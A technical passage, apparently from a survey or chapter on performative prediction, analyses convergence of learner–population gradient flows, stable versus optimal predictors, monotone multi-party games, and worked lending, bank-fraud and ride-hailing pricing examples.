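Let Λ₁ be an upper bound on the curvature of f in z. As before, λ̃ is the curvature of −log ρ̃, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures in x of the loss on people who respond and on people who don't. Suppose that W is convex, αλ̃ > Λ₁, and κ + λ₁ + λ₂ > 0. Then the population has one steady state and approaches it at the rate αλ̃ − Λ₁.

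Now suppose that the population is fast. Let r(x) be the distribution that maximizes G(ρ, x) for the current predictor. The learner follows

dx/dt = −∇ₓG(ρ, x), evaluated at ρ = r(x).

Under the same inequalities, x approaches a unique limit x∞ at the rate κ + λ₁ + λ₂. In both fast-response limits, the guaranteed rate depends only on the slower side's curvature, though the faster side's curvature must be positive so that its best response is unique. At comparable speeds, the guaranteed rate was the smaller of the two sides' rates.

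Both theorems also need assumptions about the side that responds faster. For a fast population, Conger and colleagues assume a lower bound on the curvature of f in z, upper bounds on the curvatures of −log ρ̃ and W, and a bound L on the mixed second derivative of f in x and z. For a fast learner, they assume that x·∇ₓf never falls below some constant, which keeps b(ρ) inside a fixed ball. In 2023 they stated that the logarithmic loss has this property, but for their own lending loss, log(1 + e^(3z − x)), the product equals −3z/2 at x = 3z and so has no lower bound. In that example, b(ρ) still stays inside a fixed ball, within 1/κ of x₀, because the gradient of the whole loss never exceeds 1 in size.

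The linear example with opposed objectives illustrates both limits. The coupling is f = bxz with b = 0.03, the population is pulled towards a reference mean of 0 with strength a = αλ̃ = 0.01, and the learner has κ = 0.04 and x₀ = 1. A fast learner keeps x = 1 − 0.75m, where m is the population's mean, so dm/dt = 0.03 − 0.0325m. A fast population keeps m = 3x, so dx/dt = 0.04 − 0.13x. Both limits converge to x = 4/13 and m = 12/13, the same final state as at equal speeds, but without spiralling. The actual rates, 0.0325 and 0.13, are 3.25 times the guaranteed rates of 0.01 and 0.04.

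The mean ends at 0.92 in both cases but takes different paths. With a fast learner, it climbs steadily from 0. With a fast population, it jumps to 3 as soon as the learner deploys the weight x = 1, then falls as the learner lowers the weight. Conger and colleagues saw the same pattern in their lending simulation. A fast population quickly moved past the approval threshold and partly retreated when the learner raised it, while with a fast learner the group beyond the threshold grew slowly. The final distributions had the same shape. A learner that updates slowly therefore faces larger swings along the way, even if it ends in the same place.

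### Why the fast side's reaction drops out

A fast learner changes its predictor whenever the population moves, yet each person in the model reacts only to the predictor now in use. The dynamics keep their gradient structure despite this short-sightedness because of a result that economists call the envelope theorem and optimization theorists call Danskin's theorem.

Let G_b(ρ) = G(ρ, b(ρ)) be the energy after the learner has reacted. Moving a few people changes G_b directly, through ρ, and indirectly, through b(ρ). The indirect change is ∇ₓG times the change in b(ρ). But b(ρ) minimizes G over x, so ∇ₓG is zero there, and

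δG_b/δρ = δG/δρ, evaluated at x = b(ρ).

The short-sighted population therefore follows gradient ascent on the single energy G_b. If G_b is displacement concave, the chain of inequalities that proved convergence for shared objectives works again with signs reversed. For every fixed x, G is displacement concave in ρ with constant αλ̃ − Λ₁. G_b is the minimum of G over x, and taking the minimum preserves concavity with the same constant, so G_b is displacement concave too.

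Conger and colleagues instead compute the second derivative of G_b, which contains an extra term from the learner's reaction. This term never slows convergence. In the linear example it equals b²/κ = 0.0225, exactly the difference between the actual rate and the guaranteed one. In a remark, they add a version of this term to the guaranteed rate whenever the mixed derivative of f stays away from zero. That can't be right in general. The learner in the linear example reacts only to the mean, so a population that starts with the correct mean and the wrong spread converges at the rate 0.02, not the 0.0325 that the remark implies.

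For a fast population, the corresponding function is G_d(x) = G(r(x), x), the maximum of G over all populations. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so G_d has curvature at least κ + λ₁ + λ₂. If the envelope result also holds here, the learner descends a strongly convex function, and the theorem follows. The indirect change is difficult to handle because the chain rule requires a derivative of r(x), which is a distribution that we know only as the solution of a maximization problem.

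In 2023 Conger and colleagues assumed that this derivative exists and offered two sufficient conditions for it. Both require a large enough α, together with a bound on either W or its average W∗r(x). But the theorem also requires W to be convex, and a convex function that is bounded on the whole space is constant. The average is convex too, because it combines shifted copies of W, so it must also be constant if it is bounded. Both conditions therefore leave only the case in which people don't influence each other at all.

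The proof of 2024 avoids the derivative of r(x) by trapping the slope of G_d between two others. Change one coordinate of x by a small h > 0, and write x + h for the result. The population r(x) is still available to people under x + h, although it may no longer be their best choice, so G_d(x + h) ≥ G(r(x), x + h). For the same reason G_d(x) ≥ G(r(x + h), x). Together these give

[G(r(x), x + h) − G(r(x), x)]/h ≤ [G_d(x + h) − G_d(x)]/h ≤ [G(r(x + h), x + h) − G(r(x + h), x)]/h.

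As h tends to 0, the left side tends to the slope of G in x with the population held at r(x). The right side tends to the same slope if r(x + h) tends to r(x). The same argument works for negative h, so r only has to be continuous.

To prove that the best response r(x) is continuous in x, Conger and colleagues use Γ-convergence, a notion of convergence for functionals designed so that their minimizers converge too. Let xₙ tend to x. The population's best response to xₙ minimizes −G(ρ, xₙ) over ρ. Γ-convergence requires that whenever populations ρₙ converge to ρ, the values −G(ρₙ, xₙ) don't end up below −G(ρ, x) in the limit, and that for every ρ, some sequence ρₙ converging to it has values that converge to −G(ρ, x). The curvature bounds then control the tails of the best responses, so that no mass escapes to infinity and r(xₙ) converges to r(x) in Wasserstein-2 distance.

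Without interaction, we can skip all this machinery, because the best response has the explicit Gibbs form r(x) ∝ ρ̃ exp(f/α). Substituting it into G gives

G_d(x) = α log ∫ρ̃(z) e^(f(z, x)/α) dz + V₂(x).

This derivation isn't in the two papers, but it makes their result easier to picture. The first term is a soft maximum of the loss. For large α it is close to the average loss over the reference population, and as α shrinks it approaches the largest loss that any individual could cause. Its gradient is the average of ∇ₓf over r(x), which is the envelope result. The formula requires the integral to be finite, but not αλ̃ > Λ₁. So in the lending example, where the curvature condition fails, a slow learner still converges at the rate κ + λ₁ + λ₂ if people don't influence each other.

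### How strongly the settled population reacts

In the language of performative prediction, r(x) is the distribution map D(x). The pairing argument for a fixed predictor bounded its sensitivity by M/λ, where M limits how much a unit change in x changes the force on each person, and λ is the curvature that pulls people together. Conger and colleagues don't state this bound, but with M = L and λ = αλ̃ − Λ₁ it gives

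W₂(r(x), r(x′)) ≤ L‖x − x′‖/(αλ̃ − Λ₁).

The sensitivity ε is therefore at most L/(αλ̃ − Λ₁). This also proves that r(x) is continuous without the extra curvature bounds. However, the argument assumes that the flow has well-behaved solutions, which the proof by Γ-convergence doesn't require.

A stronger entropy penalty makes the population less sensitive. In the linear example, the bound is exact and equals b/a = 3. Tripling α with the same reference distribution reduces it to 1. When the reward curves upwards in z, α has a larger effect because part of the penalty's curvature cancels Λ₁. With Λ₁ = 0.005, tripling α would reduce the bound from 6 to 1.2.

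The constant L also limits how much ∇ₓf changes when a person's features change, so it can serve as β in the basic retraining theorem, with κ + λ₁ + λ₂ as γ. The condition εβ/γ < 1 therefore holds whenever

L² < (αλ̃ − Λ₁)(κ + λ₁ + λ₂).

The fast-population theorem puts no such limit on L. The difference matters in the linear example, where the ratio εβ/γ is 0.0009/0.0004 = 2.25. Repeated risk minimization replaces a weight of x with 1 − 2.25x, so a learner that starts from 1 deploys −1.25, 3.81, −7.58 and so on, with ever larger swings, whereas gradual retraining on the same population converges to 4/13.

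Full retraining moves the weight in the right direction but much too far. If the lender moves only half of the way to the retrained weight each time, each update multiplies the difference between its weight and 4/13 by −0.625, so the weight converges to 4/13. It also converges if the lender moves any other fixed fraction of the way below about 62%.

Taking smaller steps can't stabilize the shared-objective system with the same numbers. In that system, the retrained weight is 1 + 2.25x and the resting point is −0.8. Retraining moves the weight away from that point, so smaller steps only slow the divergence.

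### What the slow learner minimizes

Like the equilibrium at equal speeds, x∞ is performatively stable but generally not a performative optimum.

It does minimize G_d, but G_d isn't the learner's loss, because it also subtracts people's own costs. Write P(x) for the performative risk. Then

P(x) = G_d(x) + R(r(x)).

The slope of G_d is zero at x∞, so the slope of P equals the slope of R(r(x)) there. A small change in the predictor that reduces people's effort therefore lowers the learner's loss by the same amount, to first order. Unless people's effort is stationary at x∞, the learner can achieve a lower loss than at this stable point.

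In the linear example, people's costs are R(r(x)) = 0.045x². The two functions are

G_d(x) = 0.045x² + 0.02(x − 1)² and P(x) = 0.09x² + 0.02(x − 1)².

The first function is lowest at the stable point, 4/13, and the second at the performative optimum, 2/11. Both penalize a large weight because it encourages gaming, but G_d includes only half of the damage from gaming.

A learner could also do better than the equilibrium in the 2023 lending simulation. Conger and colleagues compared a learner that retrained by gradient descent with one that kept its threshold fixed at 2.2, although a threshold of 1.5 would have minimized the initial loss. The fixed threshold had a higher loss at first but a lower loss by the end, and it left the population worse off than gradient descent did. They explain that a fixed decision can do better than the equilibrium because the game is not zero-sum in terms of each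 side's own loss.

They call the fixed strategy naive, but it resembles that of a learner that expects people to respond and sets a stricter standard in advance. The threshold of 2.2 beats the equilibrium, though nothing indicates that it is the best one. No fixed threshold could beat the equilibrium as measured by G_d, so the whole advantage comes from the term R. This advantage comes at the population's expense, as it does in the linear example, where the population's gain from the learner's errors, net of its own costs, is 0.0043 at the stable point and 0.0015 at the performative optimum.

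### Methods that seek the optimum

A stable point can be far worse than in these examples. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which retraining converges to the worst predictor. When the predictor is x, everyone's feature is z = εx and the loss is −βxz + γx²/2, so P(x) = (γ/2 − εβ)x². Take γ = β = 1, ε = 0.75 and x between −1 and 1. Retraining multiplies x by 0.75 each round, so x approaches 0, where the loss is 0. Every other predictor has a lower loss, down to −0.25 at x = ±1.

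The population here helps the learner, so we can rewrite the problem as a flow with shared objectives. If people incur a penalty of z²/1.5 for a feature value of z, their best response is 0.75x, and the joint energy is x²/2 − xz + z²/1.5. This energy is strongly convex, so the flow also converges to 0, where the learner's performative risk is at its maximum, even though the joint energy decreases throughout.

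To rule this out, Miller and colleagues looked for conditions that make P convex. A loss that is convex in x isn't enough, because x also moves the population. Their additional condition, mixture dominance, concerns a predictor part of the way between x and x′. For any fixed predictor, the average loss on the population D(sx + (1 − s)x′) must be no higher than on the mixture sD(x) + (1 − s)D(x′). With the usual constants, P then has curvature at least γ − 2εβ, so it is strongly convex if

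γ > 2εβ.

The 2 in γ − 2εβ comes from a short calculation. Let y = sx + (1 − s)x′. By mixture dominance, P(y) is at most s times the loss of y on D(x) plus 1 − s times its loss on D(x′). Strong convexity bounds the first loss in terms of P(x) and the second in terms of P(x′), using the gradient of the loss at y on each population. If the two gradients were equal, their contributions would cancel, leaving the curvature γ. They can differ by up to εβ‖x − x′‖, which raises the upper bound on P(y) by up to s(1 − s)εβ‖x − x′‖². The curvature γ lowers the bound by s(1 − s)(γ/2)‖x − x′‖². Because γ is halved here and εβ is not, the net curvature is at least γ − 2εβ.

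Retraining needs εβ < γ to converge, so the threshold for convexity is half the threshold for stability. Between the two, a learner may converge reliably to a bad solution. This happens in the shared-objective version of the linear example at b = 0.015, where 2εβ = 0.045 and γ = 0.04. The flow settles at x = 2.29, but the performative risk is −0.0225x² + 0.02(x − 1)², which the learner could lower without limit by choosing ever larger weights.

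Neither threshold depends on whether people's response helps or hurts the learner. With opposed objectives and b = 0.03, 2εβ is 0.18, far above γ, yet P is convex with curvature 0.22. This is because the population's response adds curvature here, while the bound allows for a response that removes it.

Miller and colleagues get a sharper result for location-scale families, in which changing x shifts and stretches a fixed distribution linearly. In one example, a forecast of a large winning margin discourages people from voting, and the actual margin shifts in proportion to the forecaster's parameters. With squared loss, P is convex however strong this effect is. The linear example belongs to such a family because its population shifts by 3x, but a population that splits into two groups, as in the lending simulation, does not belong to one.

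Even when P is convex, a learner that doesn't know D can't compute the slope of P from the data it observes. It can instead deploy slightly perturbed predictors and compare their losses, but with d parameters this takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the optimal loss. For populations that only shift, Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that needs about d/Δ samples. The learner first deploys random predictors and estimates by least squares how the data move with x, then minimizes the loss on simulated populations. Ignoring constants, for d = 10 and Δ = 0.01 this takes a thousand samples instead of a million.

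They tested both methods on the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues. When people responded weakly, both methods reached higher accuracy than two variants of retraining by stochastic gradient descent. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the method of perturbed predictors hadn't fully converged after a million. When people responded very strongly, outside the range of the convexity guarantee, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but the method of perturbed predictors never did better than a trivial classifier, despite extensive tuning. The simulator shifts everyone by the same vector, though, as the two-stage method assumes. Conger and colleagues tried a method of this kind on a population that splits in two, and it did worse than plain gradient descent.

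The two-stage method also assumes that people have finished responding when the learner measures them. In the linear example, the population takes about 460 units of time to come within 1% of its new position. If the learner measured after 69 units, it would see half of the shift, estimate a sensitivity of 1.5 instead of 3, and choose x = 4/13, so its experiments would lead it only to the stable point.

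*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a successor that computes the gradient of P by reparameterization. The idea is to write each person's features as a function of x and a random draw from a fixed base distribution, and then to differentiate through that function. In the linear example, z = ζ + 3x, where ζ comes from the reference distribution. The average gradient is

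0.09x + 0.09x + 0.04(x − 1),

which is zero at 2/11. A retraining learner sees only one of the two terms 0.09x, the one from the change in its own weight. The other comes from the population's movement. The learner can use this gradient only if it has a good model of how people respond.

### Does the slower side lead?

In all of the flows above, changing the relative speeds did not change the final state. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* In their model, the faster party makes many updates after each update by the slower party, and the process converges to the equilibrium in which the slower party leads. When the learner is slower, this equilibrium is the performative optimum.

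Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week and a filter retrains every couple of hours. A spammer who designs an email to pass the current filter will face a different one for most of the week. The spammer would do better to choose the email that performs best after the filter has adapted to it. In effect, the spammers then move first and the filter follows.

The two results differ because the slower side learns from different things. In the work of Zrnic and colleagues, it learns from the losses it incurs after the other side has reacted, so it discovers the consequences of its own moves. In the gradient flows, it follows the slope of its objective with the other side held fixed, so a slow learner never finds out that a different x would have produced a different population, however long it waits between updates. By the envelope theorem, ignoring the other side's response would do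 no harm if G were the true objective of both sides. But neither a lender nor its applicants have G as their objective, so ignoring it does harm them.

Zrnic and colleagues also found that leading isn't always an advantage. When the learner uses logistic regression and people can change their features but not their true labels, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the population leads. The same is true in the linear example, as we can check by solving for the equilibrium with each side leading in turn.

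| Who anticipates the other | x | Mean m | Learner's loss | Population's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (stable point) | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.0181 | 0.0043 |
| The learner (performative optimum) | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.0164 | 0.0015 |
| The population | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.0130 | 0.0082 |

A population that anticipates the learner limits how much it inflates the feature, because the learner gives the feature less weight the more it is inflated. The learner can then keep a weight of 0.59, much closer to the 1 it would choose if nobody responded. When the learner leads, people inflate the feature by the same amount, but only because the learner has cut the weight to 0.18.

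This makes fast retraining attractive for a platform, which can choose its own pace and monitor how quickly its users adapt. But the population has to act as a group, because one applicant among thousands has no effect on the retrained model. Each applicant therefore has a reason to inflate the feature a little more, and if everyone does, the outcome returns to the stable point. Zrnic and colleagues model the population as taking a single collective action, so this problem doesn't arise in their analysis. In their real-world example, ride-hailing drivers sometimes agree to log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage, and return once fares have risen.

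## Several learners and several populations

A bank usually has competitors, and its applicants may include both honest people and fraudsters. The convergence theorems for one learner and one population don't cover this case. They also require the two sides' objectives to be either shared or exactly opposed, but an applicant's gain from a loan rarely equals the bank's loss. In *Monotone Multispecies Flows*, Conger and colleagues replace both theorems' conditions with a single condition that applies to any number of parties, each descending its own energy.

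### Monotonicity for vectors

Suppose first that each party's state is a single point. Let sᵢ be the state of party i, which is a feature vector z for a population and a parameter vector x for a learner, and let s be the list of all n states. Party i has a cost Fᵢ(s) and moves according to

dsᵢ/dt = −∇ᵢFᵢ(s),

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient in sᵢ alone. Stack the n gradients into one vector g(s). The game is λ-monotone if, for any two states s and s′,

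(g(s) − g(s′))·(s − s′) ≥ λ‖s − s′‖².

If we run the system from two starting points, the left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance between the runs shrinks. If λ is positive, the distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt).

We can also check the condition with second derivatives. Let J(s) be the matrix of derivatives of g at s. The game is λ-monotone exactly when, for every s, all eigenvalues of ½(J + Jᵀ) are at least λ. This is ordinary strong convexity when there is only one party. With several parties, J need not be symmetric because its rows come from different cost functions, and equal and opposite influences cancel when we average J with its transpose.

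In the earlier linear example, the restoring strengths were 0.01 for the population and 0.04 for the learner. Let b still measure how much inflated features hurt the learner, but let the population's gain from them have a different strength b′:

dm/dt = −0.01m + b′x,  dx/dt = −0.04(x − 1) − bm.

The matrix ½(J + Jᵀ) has diagonal entries 0.01 and 0.04 and off-diagonal entries (b − b′)/2, so λ is positive as long as b and b′ differ by less than 0.04. If the objectives are exactly opposed, b′ = b and λ is always positive. If they are shared, b′ = −b and λ is positive when b is below 0.02, the same threshold as before. If the population gains twice as much as the learner loses, with b = 0.03 and b′ = 0.06, then λ ≈ 0.0038.

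### From points to distributions

Now let each party be a distribution ρᵢ, with a single point mass for a learner. The velocity vᵢ of a member of party i may depend on all n distributions. Take two states of the whole system, ρ and ρ′, and match the members of each ρᵢ with those of ρ′ᵢ as the Wasserstein-2 distance does. The velocities are λ-monotone if the average over matched pairs of

−Σᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)·(vᵢ[ρ](sᵢ) − vᵢ[ρ′](s′ᵢ))

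is at least λW̄(ρ, ρ′)², where W̄² is the sum of the parties' squared Wasserstein-2 distances. (Linear monotonicity, which compares distributions by mixing them, is a different condition.)

We can often find λ without working with distributions. If each member follows the gradient of a vector game, averaged over the other parties' distributions, the system has the same λ as the vector game. Adding entropy or a convex interaction within one population doesn't lower it.

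The condition only has to hold on a domain, a set of states that contains the shortest path between any two of its members. With entropy, for example, the velocity includes −α∇log ρ, which is undefined for a point mass, so the domain can include only populations that have a density.

The main theorem assumes that λ is positive, that solutions move continuously enough for W̄ to be differentiated along them, and that they never leave the domain. It has three conclusions:

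- Any two solutions satisfy W̄(ρₜ, ρ′ₜ) ≤ e^(−λt) W̄(ρ₀, ρ′₀).
- There is exactly one steady state. If it lies in the domain, every solution converges to it at the rate λ.
- If it lies in the domain and the velocities come from energies Fᵢ that are lower semicontinuous in each party's own distribution, it is also the only Nash equilibrium in the domain.

Lower semicontinuity means that when a sequence of distributions converges, the energy of the limit is no higher than the limit of the energies. This ensures that each party has a best response. The contraction proof for two opposed parties also applies here, because λ-monotonicity is the inequality it relies on.

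We have to check the two conditions on the domain for each model. Suppose everyone moves towards 0 with velocity dz/dt = −z, without noise, and the domain consists of populations with a density. The flow never leaves this domain, but it converges to a point mass at 0, which has no density. This steady state lies outside the domain, and the domain contains no Nash equilibrium. A compact domain would rule this out, but the set of populations with a density isn't compact. For two opposed parties with entropy, the 2024 theorem shows that the steady state has a density, so this problem doesn't arise.

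### Why convexity of each energy is not enough

If a game is λ-monotone, each party's energy is displacement convex in its own distribution, because we can hold the other parties fixed in the definition. The converse is false, as Conger and colleagues show with a bilinear example. In one dimension, with private curvature 1, the energies are

F₁ = ½∫s₁² dρ₁ + A₁m₁m₂,  F₂ = ½∫s₂² dρ₂ + A₂m₁m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means. Each energy has convexity constant 1 in its own distribution whatever A₁ and A₂ are, because the coupling is linear in each party's own state. But the game's monotonicity constant is

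λ = 1 − |A₁ + A₂|/2.

If A₁ = −A₂, the influences cancel and λ stays at 1, however strong they are. If A₁ = A₂ = 2, λ is −1 and the difference m₁ − m₂ grows as e^t. Each party descends a convex energy, but that energy changes as the other party moves.

### Weighing curvature against influence

With many parties, the eigenvalues of ½(J + Jᵀ) can be hard to bound. Conger and colleagues give a simpler test for parties that influence each other in pairs. Let cᵢ be a lower bound on the curvature of party i's cost in its own state, and let αᵢⱼ be the most that the force on party i can change when party j moves by one unit. (The αᵢⱼ are unrelated to the entropy weight α.) Let Λ be the matrix with the cᵢ on the diagonal and −αᵢⱼ in row i and column j off the diagonal. If every eigenvalue of ½(Λ + Λᵀ) is at least λ, the game is λ-monotone.

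To see why, take two states of the system, and let dᵢ be the distance between a matched pair in party i. Party i's own curvature contributes at least cᵢdᵢ² to the left-hand side of the monotonicity condition, and party j's influence subtracts at most αᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ. Summing these bounds over all parties gives a lower bound of d·Λd, which is at least λ‖d‖².

For two parties with c₁ = c₂ = 1 and α₁₂ = 0.5, the lowest eigenvalue is λ = 1 − (0.5 + α₂₁)/2. If α₂₁ = 1, then λ = 0.25 and the test passes. If α₂₁ = 2, then λ = −0.25 and it fails.

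Failing the test doesn't prove divergence, because the test doesn't account for the signs of the influences. Suppose the forces are linear and α₂₁ = 2. If the influences have opposite signs, the game is monotone with λ = 0.25, and the system spirals into its equilibrium at rate 1. If they have the same sign, there is a line of steady states, and the starting point determines where on the line the system comes to rest.

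The test is also too strict when 1.5 ≤ α₂₁ < 2, where it fails even though the system always converges. We can prove convergence by weighting party 1's squared distance by α₂₁ and party 2's by α₁₂. The weighted distance shrinks whenever α₁₂α₂₁ < c₁c₂, which here means α₂₁ < 2.

The test becomes harder to satisfy as the number of parties grows. If n parties all have curvature c and every pair has influence α₀, the guaranteed rate is c − (n − 1)α₀. With c = 1 and α₀ = 0.1, the test can be satisfied with at most ten parties.

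### Two banks, honest applicants and fraudsters

Conger and colleagues simulated a market with two banks and two populations of people who want to open accounts, one honest and one fraudulent. In the application they describe, the features include income, age, time at the current address and how closely an applicant's email address matches their name. The simulation uses two abstract features. Bank j has a classifier with two parameters xⱼ, an angle and an offset, and approves an applicant with probability

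p(z, xⱼ) = 1/(1 + exp(−2θⱼ·z + bⱼ)),

where θⱼ is the unit vector at the chosen angle and bⱼ is the offset.

Let aᵢⱼ be the share of population i that uses bank j. Population i descends the energy

−Σⱼ aᵢⱼ∫uᵢⱼ(z, xⱼ) dρᵢ + Σₖ∫(Wᵢₖ∗ρₖ) dρᵢ + 0.5 KL(ρᵢ|ρ̃ᵢ),

which combines the utility u of dealing with each bank, the influence of other people and the entropy penalty. Bank j descends

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ∫ℓᵢⱼ(z, xⱼ) dρᵢ + 2.4‖xⱼ‖².

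Its loss ℓ is log p for a fraudulent applicant and log(1 − p) for an honest one, so minimizing the loss favors rejecting the first and approving the second. The printed utility is 1 − p, which would make applicants seek rejection. But the description says both populations seek approval, so 1 − p is probably a misprint for p.

In one version, people don't influence each other. In the other, fraudsters interact through the kernel

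W(u) = 8 exp(−‖u‖₁/0.5) − 2 exp(−‖u‖₁),

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in the two features. Two fraudsters repel each other when this sum is below about 2.1 and attract each other weakly when it is larger. The repulsion represents fraudsters who try not to resemble other fraudsters, and the attraction limits how far they can stray.

The shares aᵢⱼ appear in the energies as given coefficients, but a separate rule adapts them by making aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(0.5ūᵢⱼ), where ūᵢⱼ is the average utility that population i gets from bank j. People therefore shift towards the bank that gives their population higher average utility.

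| Time | Fraudsters at bank 1, with interaction | Fraudsters at bank 1, without | Honest people at bank 1, with interaction | Honest people at bank 1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 73% | 65% | 3% | 7% |
| 12 | 58% | 52% | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 40% |

The fraudulent population splits into two groups with interaction but stays in one group without it. The interaction also raises the proportion of fraudsters among bank 1's customers. If the two populations are equally large, this proportion at time 12 is 84% with interaction and 68% without it. Bank 2, which starts with nearly all the honest customers, benefits from the interaction. Its proportion of fraudsters at that time is 32% with interaction and 39% without it. The final feature distributions look similar in the two versions, so this difference between the banks would not be visible from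 them alone.

Conger and colleagues observed convergence even though the system isn't λ-monotone. Monotonicity fails partly because a small rotation of the classifier has a large effect on applicants with extreme features, so the curvature of a bank's loss in the angle has no lower bound. The evidence for convergence is weaker for the shares than for the features. With interaction, bank 1's share of honest people rose from 11% to 35% between the last two recorded times, so it may still have been changing.

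The shares in the table can't come from the printed rule either. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, that rule gives each of two banks between 38% and 62% of a population, but the simulation starts with shares as low as 1%. The simulation must have used a different scale for utility or a rule that carries shares over between steps.

A bank that treats its adapting shares as fixed can settle on a classifier that is optimal for its current customers, even though a different classifier would attract better ones. Such a steady state need not be a Nash equilibrium of a game in which banks anticipate how customers will move.

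The market draws on a model by Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, where people can't change their features and can only choose which services to use and how much. A service has data only on its own users. If it rejects all fraudsters, they leave, and their data disappear from its next training set. The retrained classifier may then accept them again. Shekhtman and Dean proved that retraining on current users alone can make the system oscillate forever. They assume that some classifier can label everyone correctly. Under this assumption and certain conditions on the loss, the system converges if services also train on past users, with weights that decline over time. Each service then classifies all its users correctly, and people whose true label is negative leave the market. In the market of Conger and colleagues, shares never fall to zero under the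 share rule, so each bank always sees some of both populations.

### When the curvature vanishes at one point

Conger and colleagues also simulated a game that only just fails to be strongly monotone. Two populations with two features each have the payoff

(a/2)∫‖s₁‖⁴ dρ₁ − (a/2)∫‖s₂‖⁴ dρ₂ + (b/2)m₁·m₂,

plus entropy terms with weight 0.5. The first population lowers the payoff and the second raises it. The coupling cancels in the monotonicity condition, but the quartic terms have no curvature at 0, so the theorem gives only λ = 0.

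Without noise, this flat spot would slow convergence, as it does for a single population with a quartic cost. Noise keeps most people away from it. With a = 15, each population's equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−15‖s‖⁴), so the root-mean-square distance from the origin is 0.38, where the quartic has positive curvature. Carrillo and colleagues had already proved that diffusion can restore exponential convergence in this way for a single population.

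In the simulations, the two populations also converged exponentially for values of b up to 150. Stronger coupling made the payoff oscillate faster but hardly changed how quickly the oscillations died out. Conger and colleagues give 0.31 as an upper bound on the convergence rate across the values tested. This evidence is numerical and covers one game, so it doesn't prove a general result about several parties. The opposed game of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien keeps circling despite its noise, but there the private terms push both sides away from the centre.

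### Several learners without a flow

Performative prediction has its own theory of competing learners, in which the populations respond instantly. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives learner i a distribution map Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) that depends on every learner's parameters, so one university's admission rule can change the applications that another receives.

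They distinguish performatively stable equilibria, where each learner's predictor is performatively stable given the others, from Nash equilibria, where each predictor is performatively optimal given the others. Conger and colleagues also use the term Nash equilibrium, but each of their learners takes the populations as given, so for the learners these equilibria are of the performatively stable kind.

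The retraining theorem extends almost unchanged. Suppose each learner's loss depends only on its own parameters and data. Define γ and βᵢ as for a single learner, with the same γ for all of them, and let εᵢ be the sensitivity of learner i's data to the whole list of parameters. If

r = √(Σᵢ(βᵢεᵢ/γ)²) < 1,

there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most r. Like the matrix test, this condition gets harder to meet as learners are added. Three learners with βᵢεᵢ/γ = 0.5 pass, but four don't.

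For Nash equilibria, Narang and colleagues require that r < ½ and that the game be monotone when we freeze the predictors inside the loss functions and let only the data respond. The full game is then strongly monotone with constant (1 − 2r)γ, which for one learner reduces to the constant γ − 2εβ of Miller and colleagues.

A small pricing example shows how the equilibria differ. Two ride-hailing firms choose price increases x₁ and x₂ over a nominal price. Demand is z₁ = 10 − x₁ + 0.5x₂ for firm 1 and z₂ = 10 − x₂ + 0.5x₁ for firm 2, and each firm i minimizes −½zᵢxᵢ + ½xᵢ².

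| Outcome | Price increase | Each firm's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable equilibrium | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.86 | 8.16 |
| Joint optimum | 3.33 | 8.33 |

Firms charge too much at the stable equilibrium because they ignore the customers they drive away, and too little at the Nash equilibrium because they ignore how a higher price benefits the other firm. Here r ≈ 0.79, so the theorem guarantees that retraining converges but does not cover the Nash equilibrium. The game is still strongly monotone, with constant 1.75.

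Narang and colleagues ran a larger version with Uber and Lyft data from eleven locations in Boston. They assumed, rather than measured, that a 50% price increase reduces demand by 75%. The firms' combined objective reached 89.9% of its best possible value at the Nash equilibrium and 82.9% at the stable one. However, anticipating how demand would respond didn't always increase earnings. When one firm ignored the effect of all prices on demand, the other earned more than at the Nash equilibrium, but when firms ignored only their competitor's effect on demand, both earned less.

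The maps Dᵢ in this framework do not describe what happens among the people being scored. Narang and colleagues left combining competing learners with strategic users to future work, and the multispecies flows model both. The maps do, however, allow results that need no law of motion. Farina and Perdomo show that their argument for randomizing over past models extends to several learners with essentially the same proof.

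## Convergence without displacement convexity

For opposed objectives, the convergence theorems require the pull of the reference distribution to curve more strongly than the reward, that is, αλ̃ > Λ₁. Logistic scores make this difficult because the probability of approval is convex in z below the threshold, which drives applicants apart, and concave above it, which draws them together. A guarantee based on displacement convexity has to cover the worst value of z.

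In the 2023 lending simulation, where the curvature of the log-loss reaches 2.25 and α is 0.1, a normal reference distribution would need a variance below 0.044. If people sought a high probability of approval instead of a high log-loss, this limit would rise to 0.115.

Conger and colleagues describe the reference in their simulation as a scaled normal distribution and give no variance, but the outcome shows that the variance was above the limit. People don't influence each other in this simulation, so the steady state is proportional to ρ̃e^(f/α). The logarithm of this density has curvature of at most (Λ₁ − αλ̃)/α. If the condition held, this bound would be negative and the density could have only one peak, but the simulated population ended up in two groups.

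The same work includes a simulation with two features, where the reward is half the approval probability and α = 0.5. The requirement in z is mild there, since for weights of length 1 the variance of the reference only has to be below about 10. But this loss is also neither convex nor concave in x, with a curvature as low as −0.048‖z‖². Since z can be arbitrarily large, no penalty κ is large enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

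### Convexity along mixtures

The score's curvature doesn't affect convexity if we compare populations by mixing them instead of moving people. The average reward is linear along mixtures for any score, and the entropy term is strictly convex, so whether the energy is linearly convex depends only on how people influence each other.

Let χ = ρ₁ − ρ₀ be the difference between two populations, which sums to zero. Along the mixtures of ρ₀ and ρ₁, the interaction energy has second derivative

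∬W(z − z′) dχ(z) dχ(z′),

so it is linearly convex exactly when this expression is never negative.

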